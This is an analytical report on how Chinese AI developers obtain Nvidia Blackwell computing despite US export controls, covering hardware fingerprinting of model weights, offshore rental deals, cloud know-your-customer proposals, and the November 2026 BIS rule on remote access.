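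Before training begins, a program fills the weights with random-looking numbers. A formula generates them from a starting value called a seed, so the same seed on the same kind of chip always gives the same result. A GPU divides this job among many threads that run at the same time, and the number of threads depends on how many cores the chip has.

If a chip uses three threads to fill a row of twelve weights, the first thread supplies weights 1, 4, 7 and 10. If another chip uses four threads, the first thread supplies 1, 5 and 9. The same seed therefore produces different arrangements on the two chips.

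Training changes the weights but leaves a faint trace of their starting values. The researchers tried about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and layouts and compared each result with the published weights. With so many attempts, some will match fairly well by luck, and they calculated that the best chance match should be about 8 sigma, a measure of how far a result stands out from random variation. The strongest evidence for each of the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

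The matching layouts point to particular chip families. In Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the B200 and B300 have 148 cores, while the GB200 and GB300 have 152.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Matching chips | Estimated number used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April | B200 or B300 | 1,000–1,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–2,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | June | B200 or B300 | 500–600 |
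| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–3,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash (Ant Group) | October | GB200 or GB300 | 1,100–1,650 |

The sixth model, Kimi K3.1-Pro, has the same seed as Kimi K3 and may be a further-trained version of it. Earlier models from all four companies match Nvidia's older Hopper chips.

The test also gave the right answer for 24 of 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. The researchers reproduced the patterns of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 on physical Blackwell chips. The only alternative explanation they found was specially configured AMD hardware, which the United States also restricts. They ruled it out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and consider it very unlikely for the others.

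The test identifies the chip that created the model's starting values. A developer could create these values on one machine and train the model on another, so the result is evidence, but not proof, that the model was trained on Blackwell chips. The chip numbers in the table are based on the assumption that it was.

The estimates start from a common rule that training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of text. DeepSeek-V3, an older model, has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

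6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

A Hopper chip rated at 990 trillion operations per second and running at 35% of that speed would need about 2.6 million hours to complete DeepSeek's training run. That equals 54 days on 2,048 chips, the number DeepSeek disclosed. For newer models, the researchers had to assume the efficiency and length of the run, so their full ranges are wide. The range for Kimi K3 is 1,000 to 8,000 chips.

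The test can't locate the chips, because a GB300 has 152 cores wherever it is. The pattern would be the same if Moonshot had rented the chips openly in Thailand, rented them under another company's name, or bought them from smugglers and installed them in China. Unemployment Labs says its findings don't establish how the labs got access or whether anyone violated export controls.

Other evidence doesn't settle this either. A US official quoted in Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) said that DeepSeek's Blackwell chips were probably in Inner Mongolia, which would suggest smuggling. The official did not say how the government knew. The US government alleges that Moonshot both bought chips and rented others abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*.

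The fingerprint helps to compare some of the claims. Kimi K3's pattern fits the GB300 servers that Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had used in Thailand. It doesn't fit the B300 servers in the disputed Qingyang financing papers, and those 32 servers would hold only 256 chips. Moonshot may have used them for something else, but probably not for Kimi K3.

A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. The newest readable models from Tencent and Alibaba match Hopper chips, though newspapers have reported that Tencent rents Blackwell chips through Datasection. Tencent might use those chips to serve customers or to train models it hasn't published, and the test wouldn't detect either use. Developers now know that the test exists, so future models may not carry the same trace.

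### The BIS review of offshore rental

After Kratsios accused Moonshot, BIS began a review in which officials were compiling a list of countries with chip smuggling and another of countries where Chinese companies use chips remotely. Stanciuc points out that the second list was unusual work for an enforcement office, since remote use was legal at the time.

Washington already knew about the problem. In February, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) had called remote cloud access "a path of least resistance" for restricted organisations. But the Commerce Department had shelved several draft rules, including one that would have limited chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand because of smuggling. It was also unclear whether BIS could regulate cloud services.

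BIS can collect evidence that journalists can't. It can ask a chip seller for its records and send officers to a data centre, as it did in the Megaspeed case. In principle, it could compare a manufacturer's sales with the machines on site, then ask the provider who uses them. A list of countries is only a first step. Malaysia could reasonably be listed for both smuggling chips and renting out computing power, and an inspector would still have to determine which companies were doing which.

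The government can also be slow to act after a suspicious company is found. Commerce opened its Megaspeed investigation in 2024 and moved to put the company on the Entity List in November 2026. By then, House Democrats were seeking records of the investigation and lawmakers were examining whether officials had mishandled it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

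### How much computing Chinese companies rent

The total is uncertain, but the best-documented large deals give a sense of scale.

| Deal | Chips | What reporters established |
|---|---|---|
| Derek Aw's cluster in Brisbane | At least 2,400 H100s | Working for a Beijing company in 2024 |
| Indosat and INF Tech in Jakarta | 2,304 Blackwells | In place by October 2025 |
| Datasection in Osaka and Sydney | 15,000 Blackwells | Purchase agreements, with Tencent the reported user |
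| Aolani and ByteDance in Malaysia | About 36,000 Blackwells | A plan in March 2026 |

These add up to about 55,700 chips, almost two-thirds of them in the ByteDance plan. Only about 4,700 were clearly in place when reporters described them. The total mixes two generations of chips with different capabilities and leaves out unreported rentals.

The five training runs in the Unemployment Labs table would need 6,600 to 9,250 Blackwell chips if they all happened at once. Those chips could be rented or smuggled, and some might already appear in the list of deals, so the two totals can't be added.

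Researchers have more evidence on smuggling than on hidden cloud customers because smuggling produces indictments, seizures and shipping records. Epoch AI, a research group, uses indictments and press investigations to estimate the computing power smuggled to China. It runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation with many plausible values for the uncertain numbers to produce a range of results. The evidence includes a Financial Times report that more than $1 billion in chips was smuggled between April and July 2025, and a US indictment that accuses Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion in chips. The estimate doesn't include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

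Some chips could be counted as both smuggled and rented. Bloomberg's reporting, as Epoch AI describes it, suggests that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres hold tens of thousands fewer chips than the company imported. The missing chips may have gone to China, while those still in Malaysia may be serving Chinese customers. Counting all of Megaspeed's imports as smuggled and then adding its rentals would count the chips still in Malaysia twice.

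Nvidia's requirement that 51% of a provider's business be non-Chinese is indirect evidence that renting to Chinese customers is a substantial business. The quota would make little difference if Chinese customers never accounted for more than a small share. It suggests that some providers were near or above the limit, but doesn't show how many there were or how large they were.

The amount of concealed rental is even harder to estimate. Aw's is the only one of the four deals in the table in which the provider may not have known who the customer was.

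## Attempts to make providers verify the customer behind the customer

Through most of the 2020s, no American law required cloud providers to find out whose work they were running. The first serious attempt to change that began in 2021 and targeted hackers rather than companies short of AI chips.

### The 2021 order on cloud accounts

On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explains that foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and then moving quickly to other rented servers. If they rented through a foreign reseller that kept no record of its customers, investigators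 might never identify them, even with a court order. The order therefore covered any foreign "lessee or sub-lessee" of American computing.

Commerce requested comments that September and learned that providers collected no standard set of information, though they normally asked for an email address and a payment method. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI added two duties to the plan. American providers would have to make sure their foreign resellers also verified customers, and would have to report foreign customers who trained certain large AI models.

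### The January 2024 proposal

Commerce published a proposed rule to carry out both orders on 29 January 2024. The text, which is in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), part of an online archive of AI policy, would make every American provider write and follow a "customer identification program". Before opening an account for a foreign company, the provider would have to collect at least:

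- its name, email address and telephone number
- its principal place of business, and the country under whose law it exists
- the places from which it would use the service
- the means and source of payment
- the names of its beneficial owners, and the same kind of details about each foreign one.

The provider would also log the customer's IP addresses. BIS left national identification numbers out of the requirements because it thought them burdensome and unnecessary. The provider would then have to check the information, through documents or other means, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. Its programme would have to state when it would refuse, restrict or close an account because the checks had failed.

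The proposal defines a beneficial owner as a person who owns or controls at least 25% of the customer or has "substantial control" over it. If the two founders of the speech company each own half of the group, a provider that dealt directly with their subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur would have to record both founders and their addresses in Shenzhen. The definition works less well when ownership is more dispersed. If five founders each owned 20%, none would reach the threshold, and the provider would have to decide which of them had substantial control, a term BIS asked the public to help define. A large listed company may have no 25% shareholder. The definition also covers people, whereas the US chip rules depend on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a provider could list the beneficial owners correctly without having the parent's name.

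A more basic problem is that "customer" means whoever has the contract with the provider. In the earlier example of an American provider, a Singapore reseller and a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur, the provider's customer is the reseller. The founders own none of the reseller, so the provider's search for beneficial owners would not find them.

The proposal dealt with this by requiring foreign resellers to verify their customers too. An American provider would have to ensure that each of its foreign resellers had a written programme for doing so, and every year certify this to Commerce and submit a list of those resellers. If Commerce asked for a reseller's programme, the provider would have ten days to produce it. A provider that knew a reseller had not fixed its failings would have to end the relationship within 30 days. The provider would receive a description of the reseller's checks and the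 number of accounts the reseller had failed to verify, but the names of ordinary customers would stay in the reseller's files.

Large training runs were an exception. Under Biden's order, a foreign reseller would have to report each foreign customer that used its service to train a powerful model, and the American provider would pass the report, including the customer's identity, to Commerce. The department had not yet set the technical conditions that would trigger a report. Its general definition covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters, so a speech model might well have been too small to qualify.

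The proposal would not have stopped Chinese companies from renting, even if providers had known every customer's real name. It allowed Commerce to restrict accounts over malicious cyber activity, but it didn't bar anyone for being Chinese. It also covered only American providers and their resellers, so Indosat and Datasection, foreign companies with their own machines in Jakarta, Osaka and Sydney, would have had no duties under it.

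### What the industry objected to

One objection was cost. Commerce estimated that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents hosting companies and data centres, cited a survey in which banks reported that each review cost $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days. For a provider with 100,000 accounts, checking every account once would cost $3.9 million by Commerce's estimate and up to $450 million at the banks' rates.

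The price of banks' reviews may be a poor guide to the cost of checking somebody who wants a small server, and the survey came from Fenergo, which sells software for such reviews. The cost objection is still strong against a rule that covers everyone, but it is weak against one that covers only large customers. Checking only the 1,000 accounts that rent enough GPUs to train a serious model would cost $4.5 million at the banks' highest price of $4,500 per review. That price is less than 0.2% of the $2.4 million that the speech company would pay.

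The proposal had no such size limit. It let providers adapt their checks to the risk, but the Internet Infrastructure Coalition complained that it gave them no standard for doing so, even though a violation could bring a civil fine of $250,000 or more. Providers would also have to check American customers to determine who was foreign. The definition of a cloud service was so broad that it was unclear how many companies it covered. Commerce's low estimate was 25 providers, while the coalition pointed to a census category with more than 17,000 firms.

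Trade associations warned in CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024) that foreign customers might suspect American providers of collecting personal data for the police, and that this could disrupt the arrangement that lets companies move data from Europe to the United States. Amazon argued that the proposed Commerce Department rule might drive customers to foreign clouds or to less secure machines of their own, according to Friedman's *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal* (2024). Friedman put the number of comments at nearly 500. One, from the software trade group BSA, asked for a narrower and cheaper rule.

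The most relevant comment on hidden customers came from the US-China Business Council (USCBC, 2024), which pointed out that malicious actors can supply valid company papers and identification. The Kuala Lumpur subsidiary could do so without lying. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition also quoted a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which had concluded in 2023 that identity checks would be "unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign hackers. That committee consists of industry executives, and its conclusion applies only partly to AI chips, because a hacker can do a lot of harm from one cheap server in a few days, whereas a company that needs hundreds of linked GPUs for months usually has to negotiate with a sales team.

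Resellers also objected to giving providers their customer lists. These lists are among their most valuable assets, and resellers may reasonably fear that a provider will use them to approach the customers directly.

BIS offered providers an exemption from the identity checks if they ran an approved programme that used warning signs in account behaviour to detect and stop abuse. The Institute for Security and Technology (2024) saw promise in this, but wanted BIS to specify the minimum such programmes must include and set a fair procedure for withdrawing approval.

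Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule by December 2026. AGORA's copy, collected in March 2025, still has the status "proposed". The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes Biden's AI order as repealed, which removes the most direct basis for the duties of foreign resellers and for the reports on large training runs. But a White House (2025) notice on the national emergency over cyberattacks still listed the 2021 order among the measures taken. Commerce could therefore presumably revive the checks on American providers' own customers more easily than the duties of foreign resellers.

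### Egan and Heim's threshold

The year before the proposal came out, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) suggested checking far fewer customers much more thoroughly. Egan and Heim opposed a general ban on Chinese use of American clouds, arguing that it would push Chinese customers towards other suppliers and that a provider can cut off a rental at any moment, whereas an exporter can't recall a shipped chip. They wanted a licence requirement only for companies on the Entity List that used very large amounts of computing.

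Their checks would begin when a customer's total use reached a threshold, measured in operations, which a provider can work out from its billing records. They suggested starting at roughly the level used to train GPT-4, which outside estimates put at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the speech company's 512 GPUs are H100s and run at their full rated speed for 90 days, the total is

512 × 90 × 86,400 seconds × 990 trillion ≈ 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations,

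or about a fifth of the threshold. Nobody would have to check the speech company. INF Tech's 2,304 Blackwell chips in Jakarta, at roughly 2,500 trillion operations per second each, would pass the threshold in about 40 days.

The threshold would need frequent revision. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixth of the GPT-4 figure, so a limit fixed in 2023 would have missed one of the best-known Chinese models of the following year. Egan and Heim expected more efficient methods to bring models under the limit and wanted the government to review it regularly. A lower limit would catch more of the customers that matter but would also bring back some of the costs the industry complained about.

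A provider would set alerts at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. Before the customer reached the threshold, the provider would collect its incorporation papers and the names, nationalities and identification numbers of its directors and beneficial owners, and check them against official registers. It would ask what the computing was for and watch for changes, such as usage that looked like training when the customer had described something else. It would keep records of the customers it accepted and refused.

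The provider would report customers that met the government's definition of high risk. The risk factors would include being on the Entity List, strong links to a country of concern, money of unclear origin and large data flows to such a country. Some of these factors would again raise the problem of judging people by origin. Others, such as the data flows, would point to a customer in Shenzhen even if all its documents came from Malaysia.

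The scheme would help against layered accounts because an intermediary can change the name on an account but not the number of chip-hours the work takes. Providers would also look into subletting "where relevant" and share information to find customers that spread their purchases among them. If a company bought equally from five providers, each would see only 20% of its use. American competition law may limit what rivals can tell each other, so Egan and Heim mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. It would match a customer that gave both providers the same company number or owner, but not two front companies with different owners on paper.

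Once a reseller's account reaches the threshold, the provider still needs the reseller's help to find out who is behind the usage. If the reseller runs all its customers through one account, the provider may be unable to tell whether the total comes from one company in Shenzhen or a thousand small businesses. Egan and Heim concede that what customers say about their plans can be hard to verify, and that companies would keep hiding behind shells. They hoped that the US ownership register, which was due to open in 2024, would help, but it no longer covers American companies. They also suggested that officials make spot checks, which would be practical for a few dozen customers above the threshold but not for 100,000.

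### Making the chip seller ask

The Commerce Department has more power over companies that sell chips than over those that rent them out, because a seller may need its permission to ship. On 13 May 2025, the department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and planned to rescind it, according to the Government Accountability Office decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The bureau issued guidance with the announcement.

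One part, described by the compliance-data company Kharon, concerned chips and cloud services used to train or run models for companies headquartered in China. The supplier might need a licence if it had "knowledge", from public information or from the customer, that the work was linked to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Supplying an ordinary speech company would not meet that test, even if the company rented under its own name. A lawyer writing in the National Law Review concluded that, once the Diffusion Rule was formally gone, no US export control would restrict renting out computing power. That is slightly too broad, given the warning about military work, but it was fair for commercial customers.

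BIS also gave chip sellers a list of warning signs, including a buyer that had never received advanced chips before October 2022 and a data centre that could not confirm it had the power and cooling to run them. Megaspeed, once an inactive gaming subsidiary, would probably have matched the first. These signs help sellers recognise a sham data centre, but they are much less useful for detecting a hidden tenant in a genuine one, because the building, power supply and purchase order are all real.

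The January 2026 licensing policy for H200-class chips bound for China and Macau went further by requiring applicants to list the intended remote users from eight countries and describe the buyer's know-your-customer procedures to BIS. Since the chips are going to China anyway, these procedures are meant to keep out military users and parties on restricted lists.

If the buyer rents the chips out, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also requires the applicant to verify a promise about models trained on them. The renter must not transfer a model's weights to any end user not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS authorises it. Few other rules restrict what happens to a model after training. In the Johor rental, such a promise would apply when the engineers in Kuala Lumpur send the model to Shenzhen, regardless of who had signed for the machines.

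The list of users covers only those the buyer intends to serve when the seller applies, and a data centre may find new tenants a month later. BIS promises to confirm the accuracy of applications routinely, but its officers need Beijing's cooperation to visit a data centre in Shanghai. BIS expected 100 more applications a year and 28.3 extra hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application, which can hardly include tracing the owners of every remote tenant.

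### Three designs and a dishonest reseller

These schemes assign the checking to different parties. If everyone in the Johor example were honest, the American provider would have quite different records under each scheme.

| Design | Closest example | What the provider has on file |
|---|---|---|
| Each company checks only its own customer | 2024 proposal, for ordinary accounts | The reseller's identity and its written procedures |
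| Each company passes the end user's identity up | January 2026 list of remote users | The Shenzhen company's name, as the reseller reported it |
| The provider checks the end user itself | Microsoft's customer agreements, in part | The Shenzhen company's name, with evidence from the subsidiary |

Now suppose that the Singapore reseller knows about Shenzhen and wants to keep the sale. If it only has to check its own customer, it can write good procedures and ignore them. The provider has no customer names to check, and would probably find out only from the police, a newspaper or a former employee. Audits would help, and BIS asked in 2024 whether it should require them. An auditor who picked twenty customer files and phoned the customers could soon tell whether the reseller did any checking at all, but would see only the files that the reseller chose to keep.

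If a reseller has to tell the provider who its users are, it can hide a customer only by giving a false name. The provider can then look up the named company, ask why it needs 512 GPUs and email its director. A false report also gives the provider clear grounds to end the contract, and may give a prosecutor a case. But a careful reseller would name a real Malaysian software company, and a provider that checks only whether the company exists would miss the lie. Resellers worried about disclosing their customer lists to the provider could send the names to an auditor or a government office instead, but the provider would then rely on someone else to notice anything odd.

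When the provider checks with the subsidiary directly, the reseller can't alter the answer. In the earlier calculation, three exchanges each worked 90% of the time, so the provider got the right name in 73% of rentals. A direct check removes the reseller's exchange and raises that to 81% (0.9 × 0.9). If the reseller always lies, a provider that relies on it never gets the right name, while a direct check still works in 81% of rentals.

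That advantage depends on the subsidiary being willing to answer. If the speech company also wants to hide, the reseller can introduce a front company whose director has the right papers and an agreed story. The provider must then rely on ownership records, payments and data traffic. A direct check can also become indirect when the provider lets the reseller handle small parts of it for convenience. Microsoft's programme, for example, lets a partner vouch for the customer's agreement and choose who gets the confirmation email.

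A direct check doesn't remove the conflict of interest either, since the provider earns even more from the rental than the reseller does. Penalties therefore matter in every design. Egan and Heim recall that American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston had to pay $500,000. The emergency-powers law behind the 2024 proposal caps civil fines at the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. For the speech company's $2.4 million rental, treated as one transaction, the maximum would be $4.8 million. An American reseller making $120,000 from the deal would lose money on average if it had more than a 2.5% chance of paying the full fine. The chance could still be lower than that if regulators didn't enforce the rule, as in the early years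 of the Bank Secrecy Act.

Washington can fine an American provider more easily than a reseller in Singapore, which is a reason to give the provider the main duty of verifying customers. That doesn't cover a neocloud in Johor that owns its machines and has no American company above it. But the neocloud still needs American chips, and the November 2026 rule uses that dependence. The Bureau of Industry and Security now expects both data centres and chip exporters to investigate customers' direct and indirect owners.

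## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access

The November 2026 rule regulates the chips but does not regulate the act of renting them. Since 19 November, a company has needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows the data centre will supply a large volume of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that already has the chips needs a licence before it starts supplying such customers. The requirement is in section 744.24 of the export regulations, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides applications case by case.

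Press accounts have described the rule imprecisely. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, places the data centres in the embargoed countries, but section 744.24 applies according to where the customer is headquartered. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the research firm SemiAnalysis, says remote access now counts as an export. If remote access were an export, every login from Shenzhen might need a licence, but a provider that rents a few servers to a Chinese laboratory still doesn't need one.

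A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are, because BIS considers the risk of diversion from those countries higher than normal. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. For a new cluster in Johor, this licence requirement may matter more than section 744.24, because it applies however much computing Chinese customers use, and BIS can ask every applicant about its tenants.

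### Indirect access and the company at the top

In the earlier example, an American provider in Johor sells to a reseller in Singapore, which sells to a Kuala Lumpur subsidiary of the speech company in Shenzhen. Section 744.24 covers "direct or indirect" access, so it still applies when the provider sells through a reseller. The test also depends on where the user's ultimate parent is headquartered, so incorporating the subsidiary in Malaysia doesn't exempt the rental either. If the rental is large enough, the provider counts as supplying a Chinese company.

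The rule covers computing supplied "to or for" such a company. "For" presumably includes work that somebody else runs on the company's behalf. If an independent Singapore software firm with no Chinese owners trained a model on commission for a Shenzhen company, the computing would be for the Shenzhen company even though it never logged in. It is unsettled how far this goes, for example whether it includes a Malaysian advertising agency that uses a cluster to serve twenty clients, two of them Chinese.

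The exporter or provider needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use, which officials can infer if a company deliberately avoided the facts. The rule also introduces a duty for data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence", which includes finding out whether anyone in an embargoed country owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. Some providers used to find it safer not to ask, but failing to ask is now evidence against them.

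The duty won't expose every hidden user, since a dishonest reseller can still name a front company. It is also unclear what the provider must do if it learns who the real user is midway through the rental, when the chips were shipped long ago and their use hasn't changed.

In its summary of the rule, BIS puts the duty on data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories. It doesn't mention resellers or brokers, which may own no machines and ship nothing. The 2024 proposal would have made American providers responsible for their foreign resellers' checks. Under the November rule, a reseller in Singapore will face pressure mainly through its contract, when a provider that needs to know who its users are refuses to sell to anyone who won't name those users.

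### Chips that are already in place

US export law treats a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country as a "transfer (in-country)", even if nobody moves the item. BIS uses this definition to regulate chips that left the United States years ago. Suppose a neocloud in Osaka bought 1,000 H100s in 2024 for Japanese customers. It would now need a licence before leasing all of them to a company in Beijing, because the lease would change their use even though the chips would stay in their racks. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies to whoever has the chips, even if they took no part in the original sale.

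Foreign manufacturers can't avoid the rule by building American chips into their own servers. Ordinarily, a foreign-made product falls outside US export rules if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster explains that anyone who knows about the prohibited use can't rely on this allowance, known as *de minimis*.

### The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP

Section 744.24 applies when the access exceeds 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. For Nvidia's H100 and B200, at eight bits:

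H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

B200: 4,500 × 8 = 36,000

Nvidia's specification sheets often show twice these speeds because they include the gain from sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic. The regulatory measure excludes it. Dividing 12,000,000 by the two ratings gives 757.96 H100s or 333.3 B200s, so a data centre exceeds the limit with its 758th H100 or its 334th B200.

Most of the documented rentals involve chips rated far above or far below this. The A100 is rated at 4,992, while the chips in INF Tech's GB200 racks, which are slightly faster than the B200, are rated at about 40,000 each.

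| Rental or request | Total TPP | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One server with eight A100s, as a Shenzhen university rented in 2024 | 39,936 | 0.3% |
| The speech company's 512 GPUs, if they are H100s | 8.1 million | 68% |
| The same 512 GPUs, if they are B200s | 18.4 million | 1.5 times |
| 4,000 A100s, requested by an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China | 20.0 million | 1.7 times |
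| Derek Aw's 2,400 H100s in Brisbane | 38.0 million | 3.2 times |
| INF Tech's 2,304 chips in Jakarta | 92.2 million | 7.7 times |
| Datasection's 5,000 B200s in Osaka | 180 million | 15 times |

INF Tech could have kept only four of its 32 racks without its provider needing a licence under section 744.24. A university would have to rent about 300 servers like the one in the table to reach the threshold. BIS seems to have aimed the rule at companies that train large models and accepted that laboratories would go on renting small amounts of computing power.

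TPP measures speed, so the length of the rental makes no difference. At the 35% efficiency assumed earlier, 757 H100s could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in about five months, and the provider would need no licence under this section. Egan and Heim's 2023 scheme counted a customer's total operations, which would eventually have covered a long rental of a medium-sized cluster. However, a provider can apply the BIS threshold on the first day by counting machines, without the months of usage records that a running total needs. DeepSeek-V3 is also an old model. The smallest of the five training runs for which Unemployment Labs estimated chip numbers used 500 to 600 Blackwell chips, which would be at least one and a half times the threshold if they were in one place.

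### Whose computing counts towards the total

A data centre with two Chinese tenants, each renting 512 H100s, supplies them with 16.2 million TPP in total, though neither tenant exceeds the threshold alone. BIS's wording leaves unclear whether the two should be counted together. Its summary of the rule refers to computing supplied to "companies", while its fuller description refers to "an entity". Morrison Foerster use the plural and suggest that operators consider separating the machines that serve Chinese-headquartered customers from the rest, which makes most sense if all those customers count together.

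Whether BIS adds customers together or counts each company separately matters most to the largest clouds. If BIS adds them together, 95 Chinese laboratories renting one eight-H100 server each would exceed the threshold. A provider like AWS would then have to find every customer with a Chinese parent, including the small ones behind resellers, to calculate its total. If BIS counts each company separately, AWS could ignore customers too small to exceed the threshold on their own.

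Data centres also count together when they are linked. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sites that pool their machines, share work and keep copies of the same data, so that they operate as one. A digital connection between them is enough. Large clouds design their sites within a region to work in roughly this way. The firm considers the threshold and the method of adding up sites key issues for companies to raise in public comments to BIS, which are due by 19 January 2027.

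### Leased clusters and foreign-registered tenants

The rule fits rentals of whole clusters best. Indosat knew that INF Tech was its customer, and the lease was well above the threshold, so an identical deal today would need a licence under section 744.24 and another for sending chips to Indonesia. Datasection supplied its end customer, reportedly Tencent, through an intermediary, which is indirect access. But Japan and Australia are not among the five countries, so nobody has to apply for a licence there unless they know about a large Chinese user. For clusters in Osaka and Sydney, the rule therefore depends heavily on the operator asking who the end users are and disclosing what it learns.

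The rule clearly covers a Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen group. A Singapore company with no parent, owned personally by two people who live in Shenzhen, is harder to classify. The owners are persons in China, so the provider should identify them in its due diligence. But the licence requirement depends on where the company has its headquarters, and the owners' home addresses don't determine that. If the managers really work in Singapore, the rental may not need a licence under this section. If the owners run everything from Shenzhen, the Singapore office is a headquarters in name only. The provider has to find out where the company is actually run.

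### Marketplaces and scattered sites

A Chinese user who rents a few GPUs on Vast.ai or Akash is almost certainly outside section 744.24. The owner of the machine may have only eight GPUs. The *Agora* project, which trained a model on 330 volunteered machines, had computing power equal to about 41 H100s, or 5% of the threshold. Few marketplace renters need more than that. A renter who takes an entire 1,000-chip cluster through a marketplace is in the same legal position as any other large tenant, although the cluster's owner may know only the renter's wallet address.

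The rule has a gap when a customer spreads its demand over separate sites. If a company rents 500 H100s in Johor and 500 in Osaka from unrelated providers, its total is 15.8 million TPP, but each data centre supplies only 7.9 million. Neither provider would normally know about the other rental. But the export regulations forbid transactions intended to evade them, so a customer that split an order for that purpose could be breaking the law even if each site was below the threshold.

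Splitting up the machines also has a technical drawback. Training one large model on both clusters would require connecting them, and BIS might then regard the two data centres as linked. It isn't clear whether a customer's own software would count as linking sites that their owners run separately. The question would hardly have mattered until recently, when engineers became much better at training over slow connections. Finished models can run without such a link, so the threshold restricts inference less than it restricts training, even though BIS says it is concerned about both.

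### Chips inside the United States

A Chinese company that rents 5,000 GPUs in Texas probably doesn't trigger section 744.24. BIS wrote that the control covers data centres "wherever located", but it applies to exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The regulations define an in-country transfer as one within a foreign country, so chips that an American provider buys and installs in the United States don't fall into any of these categories. The rule's summary also refers to "overseas" data centres.

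The 2009 letter, under which selling computing time is not an export, therefore still seems to govern rentals inside the United States. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the new rule doesn't, on its face, entirely overturn that position. On this reading, RiCloud, the San Jose company with a parent in Shenzhen, could rent out its machines in California much as before, subject to sanctions and the rules on weapons and military intelligence work.

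One argument for leaving this open is that American courts and investigators can reach a server in Texas, and the government could have it switched off far more easily than one in Johor. But if the worry is that Chinese companies will train powerful models on American chips, the server's location makes little difference to the finished model.

### The exception for recommender systems

The licence requirement doesn't apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks the next video on a social network or suggests products in an online shop. BIS reasons that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. The exception matters a lot to companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, which serve customers around the world from data centres outside China. Without it, a data centre in Malaysia might need a licence to run TikTok's feed.

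The exception is hard to apply because the same GPUs can recommend videos in the morning and train a language model in the afternoon. Recommendation models increasingly use the same basic design as language models, and a provider that rents out bare metal sees power use and traffic, which may not distinguish the two. ByteDance planned to use Aolani's cluster in Malaysia both for research and to serve customers, so only part of the work might fall under the exception. A provider could write the permitted use into the lease, but it would then rely on the tenant's account of what the machines were doing, and a tenant could hide a training run by describing it as recommendation work.

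### Services that began before the rule

A data centre that was already supplying large Chinese customers before the rule came out has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if it wants to continue. Otherwise it will "face future export restrictions". (Shipments already on their way on 19 November had a separate grace period of about a month.)

The odd wording of that threat may reflect a weak point in the legal design. If the chips arrived in 2025 and the tenant hasn't changed, nobody is exporting the chips or changing their use, so BIS has no new transaction to license. BIS can still deny the data centre more chips, which could put a growing neocloud out of business. But an operator with a full building and a three-year lease might keep collecting the rent and buy no more chips. It is unclear whether BIS would also treat continued service as a violation.

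Morrison Foerster object to a series of "significant but contestable assertions" in the document about the legality of earlier deployments that Chinese companies used remotely. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" and says that sending chips "for" companies headquartered in China already required a licence. If "for" includes a tenant who never receives the hardware, officials could argue that a deal like INF Tech's was illegal from the start.

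There are strong arguments that the old rules did not cover these deals. Companies relied on what BIS had told them in 2009 and 2014. If the old rules had already covered the deals, BIS would have had little need for section 744.24. The 90-day period for existing services also fits better with those services having been lawful before the new rule.

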